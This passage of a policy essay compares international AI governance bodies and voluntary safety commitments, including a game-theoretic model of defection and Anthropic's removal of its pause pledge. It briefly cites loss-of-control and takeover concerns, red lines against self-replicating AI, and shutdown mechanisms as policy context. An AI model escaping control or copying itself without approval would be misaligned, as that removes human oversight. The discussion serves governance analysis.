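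The rule against recommendations is especially important because Bengio is the chair. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and he has the final say over a report meant to represent the whole field. If the report recommended a halt, sceptics could reasonably say that he had used their names to support his campaign. Because it makes no recommendations, Narayanan can advise on the evidence and still oppose Bengio's policies elsewhere.

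Staying neutral does not always keep members. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, although neither recommended policies. Choosing what to cover also means setting priorities. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition omits these to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues explain that the evidence is thinnest there and that other bodies, including a new United Nations panel, can cover the broader concerns. This division of labour is sensible, but it removed several of the AI ethics community's main subjects from the best-known joint review of the evidence.

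### The UN panel's "broad consensus"

The United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair must come from a developing country. Their reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the panel may not cover military AI.

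Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Its members include Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online, and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, so the panel's range is at least as wide as the International AI Safety Report's. According to the Inquirer, the United States objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members and refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

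The Assembly did not say how the 40 members should settle their disagreements. An earlier proposal, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), had suggested notes of dissent and an advisory council that could amend and approve reports by a two-thirds majority if it failed to reach consensus. If the 40 members need unanimity, one of them can block a sentence. If they need two thirds, it takes 14 to block it, and if a chair decides, no other member can.

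The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) was the panel's first publication and came out about three months after its members first met, in March 2026. It describes its contents as "a broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. This protects individual members, since any of them can privately disown any sentence, but it doesn't show readers which sentences the members disagreed on.

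The difference from the International AI Safety Report is clearest on loss of control. In its executive summary, the UN panel warns that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems are lacking. It does not mention the experts who consider such outcomes implausible. The panel does list subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as AI's effects on employment and the extent to which it helps people make biological weapons. However, such a list does not show whether people disagree, because a group can lack a confident conclusion either when everyone is unsure or when its members are sure of opposite answers.

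In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the panel for smoothing over its disagreements, even though it says its job is to document both consensus and disagreement. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and explain how it treats minority views. They also object that it emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of its most prominent members study, and covers harms from existing systems in much less depth.

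That last complaint is a little harsh. The panel's members wrote at length about sexual deepfakes, chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts, and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly or not at all. One of their examples is a translation system that told Tigrinya speakers they had received intravenous "insecticides" when it should have said antibiotics. But the complaint about method is hard to answer, because without a published procedure nobody outside the panel can tell whether its emphasis reflects the evidence or who its members are.

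Tucker and colleagues raise a similar problem about money. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave or any conditions. The Omidyar Network also sits on the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which campaigns for particular rules. This is not evidence that anyone influenced the panel, but a published list of interests would let readers judge such connections for themselves. Dignum discloses her own connection to the panel, having served on the UN body that recommended creating it.

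### A dialogue that cannot decide anything

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to companies, civil society and all 193 member states. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the preparations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments prioritised help with building AI capacity, while most other groups prioritised safety. The panel presented its findings, but its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its work on evidence.

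The Dialogue lets participants keep disagreeing because they don't have to adopt anything. Its two co-chairs summarize what people said. A government that wants strict rules for frontier models and one that mainly wants cheaper computing power can both find their views in the summary without having promised each other anything. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a later discussion saw the meeting as a real opportunity for the Global South to shape AI governance, though some found it abstract.

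On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments for something firmer, a framework for managing AI risks with credible and independent oversight, to be developed within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that governments must use the Dialogue and the panel to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

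Neither body is well suited to this. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings", which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy in the session that opens that September. In the same review, the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. His year could easily end before governments agree on who should negotiate.

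### Writing Europe's code of practice

The European Union has gone furthest in turning a mixed group's discussions into detailed rules. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice explains how they can comply. The European Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to chair the four working groups that drafted the code. Bengio chaired the one on technical measures against the most serious risks. Nearly a thousand people took part in the opening session in September 2024, including model developers, academics, authors' organisations and civil society groups.

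The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and participants commented on each one. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Participants could influence the text but not vote on it. The chairs settled the wording, so a thousand people with incompatible demands could not delay it indefinitely.

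Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, argued in April 2025 that model developers had enjoyed privileged access, including dedicated workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups had fewer ways to press their case. Meta, on the other side, refused to sign the finished code and said it went beyond the law. The chairs had a good reason to consult developers closely, since they were writing technical rules for systems that few outsiders could examine, but the private access mattered more because the chairs also decided the text.

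The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to assess, but by the third draft the chairs had moved it to a list of risks that companies should merely consider. This change mattered a great deal to the AI ethics community. In the final code, every signatory with a model in the top category must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also think about risks to fundamental rights when it looks for further systemic risks, but it has far more room to decide that none qualifies.

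The code is therefore specific partly because one group lost the argument. Critics of the change could object in their comments and in the press, but the code's first list names four dangers, and the code doesn't record that many participants wanted discrimination to be a fifth.

### Agreement among invited scientists

Some bodies avoid much of this conflict by choosing a narrower question or group. Singapore's government brought together about a hundred researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions to produce the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025. They divided technical safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. They also looked for research that competitors would have a reason to share, much as rival airlines share information about accidents.

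People can agree on questions more easily than on answers. A researcher who thinks loss of control is implausible can support tests for it because she expects the results to prove her right. The resulting list names specific topics but leaves out who should pay for the research and how the findings should be used. It also covers only technical work, so the dispute over who controls AI did not have to come up.

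The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries by invitation. Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao attend regularly. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI. For example, they said no AI system should help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. These red lines are unusually concrete for an agreement across the most important geopolitical divide in AI. But the participants already shared a fear of catastrophe, and they did not have to speak for their governments. On the questions in the earlier debates, they disagreed far less than the people who met in New Orleans.

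One red line has also become less clear. METR credits AI with speeding up Anthropic's research, and the company's managers have presumably approved that use of AI. It may therefore meet the requirement of "explicit human approval", but some of the scientists who wrote that phrase probably meant something stricter.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tries to bring the two research communities together. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as its president. Participants in a conference can keep disagreeing. Someone who studies biased hiring software and someone who studies deceptive models can present papers on the same afternoon without endorsing each other's work. This might reduce the lack of contact that Roytburg and Miller measured. It produces little joint policy unless the leadership drafts a text, and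 the association then faces the same questions about wording and dissent as other joint bodies.

### Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

A member who cannot change a text or record an objection can still leave. Access Now, an international digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020, about a year after joining. Large technology companies had founded the partnership in 2016 to work on good practice in AI. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups.

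In its letter of resignation, Access Now said it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the partnership. It had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also said that because the members held "radically differing views", their joint publications were of little use to an organisation with strong positions of its own. Access Now wanted red lines and an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and it had concluded that the partnership would never support such a ban.

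VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) reports that the partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She pointed to incremental changes by member companies but declined to name the companies involved in the partnership's work on fairness. On facial recognition, she said the partnership was not always in the best position to take a stance.

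The partnership had taken a fairly specific position on another subject, opposing the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. Facial recognition was more difficult because its members included Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known vendors, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups that campaigned for bans. The partnership published an educational guide to the technology and took no position on whether anyone should use it.

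Nonprofits made up most of the membership, but this did not give them control. Outsiders also could not easily see what each member had argued for, because the partnership rarely disclosed who had contributed to its policy papers. Access Now's name could therefore lend credibility to a paper it had argued against. This is a serious drawback of membership for a campaigning organisation, whose reputation depends on taking clear positions. Groups that stayed, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, could still campaign for bans under their own names, so Access Now was not forced out, but left because it decided its time was better spent elsewhere.

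### Which agreements stayed specific?

| Body | Mandate and output | Who chooses the participants | Who settles the text | What a dissenter can do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Review evidence; no recommendations | Governments nominate advisers, the chair appoints writers | The chair | Ask for a footnote or appendix, under the first report's rules | Britain provides the secretariat, with help from Mila |
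| UN scientific panel | Review evidence; no prescriptions | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The 40 members, by an unpublished rule | Rely on a general disclaimer | Three governments and a private fund |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discuss governance; a summary | All states may attend, with other groups | Two co-chairs | Speak or send a submission | The UN and voluntary donors |
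| EU code of practice | Explain how to comply with a law | Interested groups apply, the AI Office appoints the chairs | The thirteen chairs | Comment on drafts; companies can refuse to sign | The European Commission |
| Singapore Consensus | List research priorities | The organisers | The organisers, with comments from participants | Withhold their name | Singapore's government |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Short statements on catastrophic risk | The organisers | The participants | Decline to sign | Donors |
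| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Conferences and occasional appeals | Members apply to join | Each author; the leadership for appeals | Present a different view | Donors |
| Partnership on AI in 2020 | Guidance and position papers | The partnership admits organisations | Its staff, after consulting members | Campaign separately or leave | Companies and foundations |

Most of the mixed groups that wrote specific texts had someone who could finish the text without every member's consent. Bengio could do this for the International AI Safety Report, and the thirteen chairs could do it for the European code. The International Dialogues did not need one because the organisers had invited people who already agreed on the main danger. Texts became vague or never appeared when members with opposing interests all had to accept them. The Partnership on AI's silence on facial recognition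 is the clearest example.

Bodies that made no policy recommendations also tended to be more precise about evidence, but leaving out recommendations was not enough on its own. The UN panel had the same ban on recommendations as the International AI Safety Report and shared one of its leaders, but it told readers much less about where its members disagreed.

This comparison of eight cases is not a controlled test, so the results could easily have other explanations. The European drafters had the backing of a law with a set start date, which might have led to a specific code under almost any voting rule. The UN panel had three months and members from every region, while Bengio's other team had about a year and an earlier edition to build on. The cases are also not independent, because Bengio had a leading role in at least five of them, and some of their similarities may be due to him.

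Giving a chair the last word also creates a problem of trust, as the argument over discrimination in the European code shows. Appeal courts partly solve this by letting a majority decide the case while judges who disagree publish their reasons under their own names. Sunstein's judges can settle on a narrow ruling partly because a colleague who cannot accept it can write separately. The offer of a footnote or an appendix in the first International AI Safety Report came closest to this practice.

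Naming dissenters would be risky for a body like the UN panel. A scientist might hesitate to contradict her own government in public, and a lone sceptic could get as much attention as the 39 people who disagreed with him. The panel could avoid both problems, without making anyone pretend to agree, by publishing how many members hold each view but not their names. If 31 of the 40 members considered loss of control a serious possibility and nine did not, a legislator would learn more from those figures than from "a broad consensus".

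## What makes a shared commitment last?

When Access Now left the Partnership on AI, the other members could continue much as before. A company dropping a promise to test its models or slow down is more serious, because others may have made the same promise only on the condition that it did too.

Some signers leave because circumstances change. The United States left the ABM Treaty after deciding that its main enemies were no longer the ones the treaty had been written for. Others leave when signers have to apply a vague clause and disagree about what it means. Companies can all promise to act on "serious" risks, but they may disagree about what counts as serious when a model passes some tests for danger and fails others. Leaving can also become profitable, such as when a company that has promised to hold back a model sees that a rival is about to take its customers.

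### When breaking a promise pays

Game theorists have a standard way to work out when breaking an agreement is worthwhile. Suppose several AI companies agree to hold back any model that fails a safety test. A company that breaks the agreement gains g once, from the customers it wins before the others react. In every later year it loses c, because the others stop cooperating with it. It gives less weight to later losses, multiplying next year's by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the following year's by δ², and so on.

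The future losses add up to c(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals cδ/(1 − δ). The company does at least as well by keeping its promise if this total is no smaller than g, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ g/(g + c)

If g is 5 and c is 2, the company stays when its discount factor is at least 5/7, or about 0.714.

Economists often use the discount factor to represent impatience, but it can also represent the chance that the game continues. Suppose a company sees a 5% chance each year that the matter will be settled for good, perhaps because somebody builds strong AGI and nobody else can catch up. After that, its partners' goodwill is worth nothing to it. Its discount factor is 0.95, and it stays because leaving would gain it 5 but bring future losses totaling 38. If a company instead puts the yearly chance at 30%, its discount factor is 0.70 and its future losses total only about 4.7, so it leaves.

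This illustration uses invented numbers, but it shows how short timelines can weaken a commitment that relies on future goodwill. The second company expects less time in which it could be punished, though it is no greedier than the first.

Short timelines can also have the opposite effect. A chief executive who thinks racing might end in disaster will subtract that danger from g, which may leave nothing. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, and that he gave this as a reason to slow down. The company most likely to leave is one that thinks the race will end soon and that winning it would be safe.

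Quick detection and immediate penalties also help an agreement last. If a company has a discount factor of 0.80 and its partners notice a broken promise at once, its future losses total 8 and it stays. If they need an extra year to notice, it collects the gain from breaking the promise twice, worth 9 in all, while the losses start later and total only 6.4, so it leaves. An immediate fine of 0.34 would be enough to keep a company with a discount factor of 0.70. At a factor of 0.50, future losses total only 2, and the fine would have to be at least 3.

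### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting the weights of unreleased models. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

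In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

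These scores measure disclosure, not compliance. A company that guarded its weights well but kept quiet about it, perhaps for good security reasons, would score zero. The companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. High scores are also hard to interpret, because a company could earn a point for something it would have done without any pledge.

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledges for much of this uncertainty. The wording was often vague, and the White House gave the same duties to companies with very different businesses and set up no way to monitor what they did. It also changed which models the pledges covered. The first seven companies' pledges applied to models more powerful than any then released, but when eight more companies joined in September 2023, the pledges applied to models more powerful than each company's own best.

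President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' commitments. A company has little reason to withdraw from a commitment that requires little and that nobody checks, so the fact that a commitment has lasted is not good evidence that it works.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise that was easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, explaining which levels of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below those levels, it would not develop or deploy it. Williams and Freund count twelve companies with such frameworks in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI. Anthropic published the first in 2023. By their count, at least four of the sixteen had not produced one a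 year after the deadline.

Most of the companies published frameworks, which legislators in California, New York and the European Union later built on. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could avoid breaking its promise by moving a threshold, which is much less visible than releasing a model it has called intolerable.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was a conditional commitment, a promise to take a specific step if a specific event occurs. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause.

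In its account of the change, Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

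Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

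Competition made the commitment harder to keep. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the repeated game, faster rivals increase g, the amount a company gains by breaking its promise. If g rises from 5 to 12, the discount factor needed to keep the promise rises from 0.714 to 0.857, so a company at 0.80 that used to keep its promise will now break it.

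Critics thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model. Williams and Freund share this concern. They argue that a real pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously. In their view, a report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies continuing will not get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

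Some people also felt misled, because they had thought the promise was binding when it contained an escape clause. The original version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. More than a year before Anthropic dropped the promise, the second version made it much weaker by letting the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

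Williams and Freund still came to see the new policy more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also accept that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. They prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it will not keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public list of safety goals and regular risk reports, which also cover internal models if the company thinks they pose significant extra risk. But the company sets the goals, judges its own progress, and has to accept outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances.

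Version 3.0 also changed the threshold for automated research so that it applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR's November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's pace is close to that threshold. An earlier version set a lower threshold and would have required a case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 only required the company to pursue the relevant goals on its own list. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

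### From a call to slow down to the Paris Call

On 12 September 2026, less than seven months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace across the industry, independent auditors and international cooperation on rules. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed that a slower pace was needed. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed the idea within nine hours.

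Anthropic had objected to slowing down alone. A slowdown by everyone removes much of the advantage a rival would gain, so the company's two positions are less contradictory than they look. But The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go in imposing limits or checks. Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast". Without an agreed measure of speed, a company could release a stronger model every month and say it would otherwise have released two. The White House accord later that month was also voluntary.

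The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. Others could still sign afterwards, so the official lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

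In the text's firmest promise, developers commit to building mechanisms that can stop their models, including unreleased models in training or internal use. They also commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise to support independent evaluation is much weaker, because it applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that does not allow outside evaluation could cite that as its existing practice and continue to refuse.

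Much of the rest of the declaration commits the signers to very little. They "recognize the value" of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation on serious incidents would help. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. It is an incompletely specified agreement, in which the signers accept accountability but leave most of its content for later.

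The text could still become more useful if a government adopted a demanding safety standard, because the signers promise to comply strictly with standards that national authorities establish or recognise. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would help outsiders compare models.

### The teachers' contract

In September 2026, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and its New York City affiliate announced an agreement with Microsoft that covers only the AI products companies sell to schools. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, called anything less than legally enforceable provisions "simply a wish list", according to the AFT.

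The unions and Microsoft disagree about whether many pupils should use AI at all. Weingarten has called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools, and the head of the New York City union supports the city's one-year ban on student use in most grades. Microsoft wants to sell AI to schools. They could still agree on what a company may do with pupils' data when a school uses its products, which makes this a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement.

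The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) sets unusually concrete duties. A company may not train AI models on pupils' or teachers' data, with a narrow exception for safety and security. It must report a data breach within 72 hours. It may not offer pupils companion-style features designed to foster emotional attachment. Within twelve months, it must pay for a peer-reviewed study of how well AI products used in schools work for different groups of pupils, and it may not choose the researchers or edit their findings.

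According to Microsoft's fact sheet *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, any American school district has been able to add these protections to its contract since 1 November without renegotiating it. A district that does so can cancel the contract if Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not fix it, and can seek damages. The academy, a teacher-training body and the other party to the agreement, can publicly remove Microsoft from the standard, and Microsoft must then announce the removal on its own website.

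Microsoft's student privacy agreement has significant gaps. Districts get the protections only if they ask for them. General-purpose products are excluded even when schools use them, so an office assistant on a teacher's laptop may not be covered. The agreement also lets Microsoft use de-identified usage data from its school products to improve them, though not to train generative models. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, cites research showing that AI can often identify people from anonymised data by combining details.

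Enforcement may also be slower than the unions' language suggests. The company gets a "reasonable" time to fix a breach, with no fixed limit, and the academy cannot remove the company for an unfinished fix while it is working diligently on one. The AFT created the academy through a $23 million partnership with Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the academy may be reluctant to expel one of its founders.

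Anthropic's own agreement with the unions took effect on 10 November, the day after the company signed the Paris Call. Modan (2026), in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*, reports that the agreement is legally binding, covers the company's existing contracts with school districts, and limits the use of pupils' and teachers' information to authorised educational purposes. Anthropic and Microsoft have therefore both made a stricter commitment on school data than the loose one they signed on their most dangerous models.

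### Five design features

The table compares these commitments on five features that might help an agreement last.

| Commitment | Specific duties | Outside verification | Agreed triggers | Review dates | Cost of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | Few | None | None | None | Reputation |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework | Anyone can see whether it exists | Each company sets its own | One deadline, February 2025 | Reputation |
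| Anthropic's policy before 2026 | Detailed for the nearest risks only | Limited | Capability thresholds, judged by Anthropic | Anthropic could revise it at any time | Reputation |
| Calls for a slower pace, September 2026 | None | Proposed | None | None | Reputation |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Shutdown mechanisms and disclosure | "Where appropriate" | None | None | Reputation |
| School standard, September 2026 | Many, some with deadlines | Security certificates and an independent study | A data breach, or a violation left unfixed | Two-year term, renewed in writing | Public removal, lost contracts, damages |

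The school standard does best on paper, but it is three months old and has not yet been through a serious dispute. It is also easier to keep. A company that holds back its best model gives up far more than Microsoft does by not training on pupils' essays. Microsoft probably gives up little, and it gains customers who might otherwise refuse to buy. Its g in the repeated game is small, so it might keep even a badly designed promise.

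Specific duties make it possible to say when someone has broken a promise, which is why the deadline in Seoul was more useful than a general call to slow down. But they do not guarantee results. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, at least in public evidence, even though it was among the more concrete White House pledges. A specific duty may do little more than a vague one if nobody can check whether it has been met.

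None of the commitments on frontier models has had much outside verification, so the case for it rests more on theory than on this record. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) describes a meeting where governance specialists noted that no independent international institution has the mandate or capacity to check whether AI commitments are being met. Even the school standard relies partly on trust. Its security certificates show that a company manages data carefully, but the main evidence that the company did not train on pupils' work is an annual statement signed by one of its senior officers, which the academy has to request.

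The triggered halt in the earlier payoff example appealed to both camps only because the warning sign was fairly reliable. Anthropic, by contrast, could not determine from its tests whether a model had crossed its thresholds. It had to make that judgment itself, and it stood to lose a lot if it declared that a model had crossed one. An agreed trigger would probably work better if an outside body made the judgment and the signer could actually take the step that followed. "Pause unless you can stop a hostile state from stealing the model" fails the second condition if the company is not in a position to pause.

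Whether an agreement lasts depends as much on who may revise it as on when. Anthropic could change its policy alone, while the school standard continues beyond two years only if both sides renew it in writing. If an agreement has a fixed end date, a company that cheats in the final year has no later cooperation to lose. The standard partly deals with this by making the ban on training permanent, even after the agreement ends. The Montreal Protocol avoids the problem by having regular expert reviews instead of an end date.

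Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after it weakened them, and the signers of the November statement against the company cited the weakened pledges. The risk to its reputation was not enough to stop Anthropic. Fines could add to the deterrent, but the maximum under California's SB 53 is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the companies with the strictest duties. People who expect strong AGI soon have the most reason to want large, immediate penalties, because they expect little time for a bad reputation to hurt a company.

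Companies are also less likely to join a commitment that is hard to leave. Google and Meta did not sign even the Paris Call, which they could have left easily. The unions got around this problem by using their influence over customers. Participants in the meeting that Tewari and Hickok describe similarly proposed that large institutional buyers make safer practices a condition of purchase. For example, a government could refuse to buy AI from any company that did not allow audits during training. That would put pressure on a company that wants to sell its models, but much less on one that keeps its strongest model for its own research.
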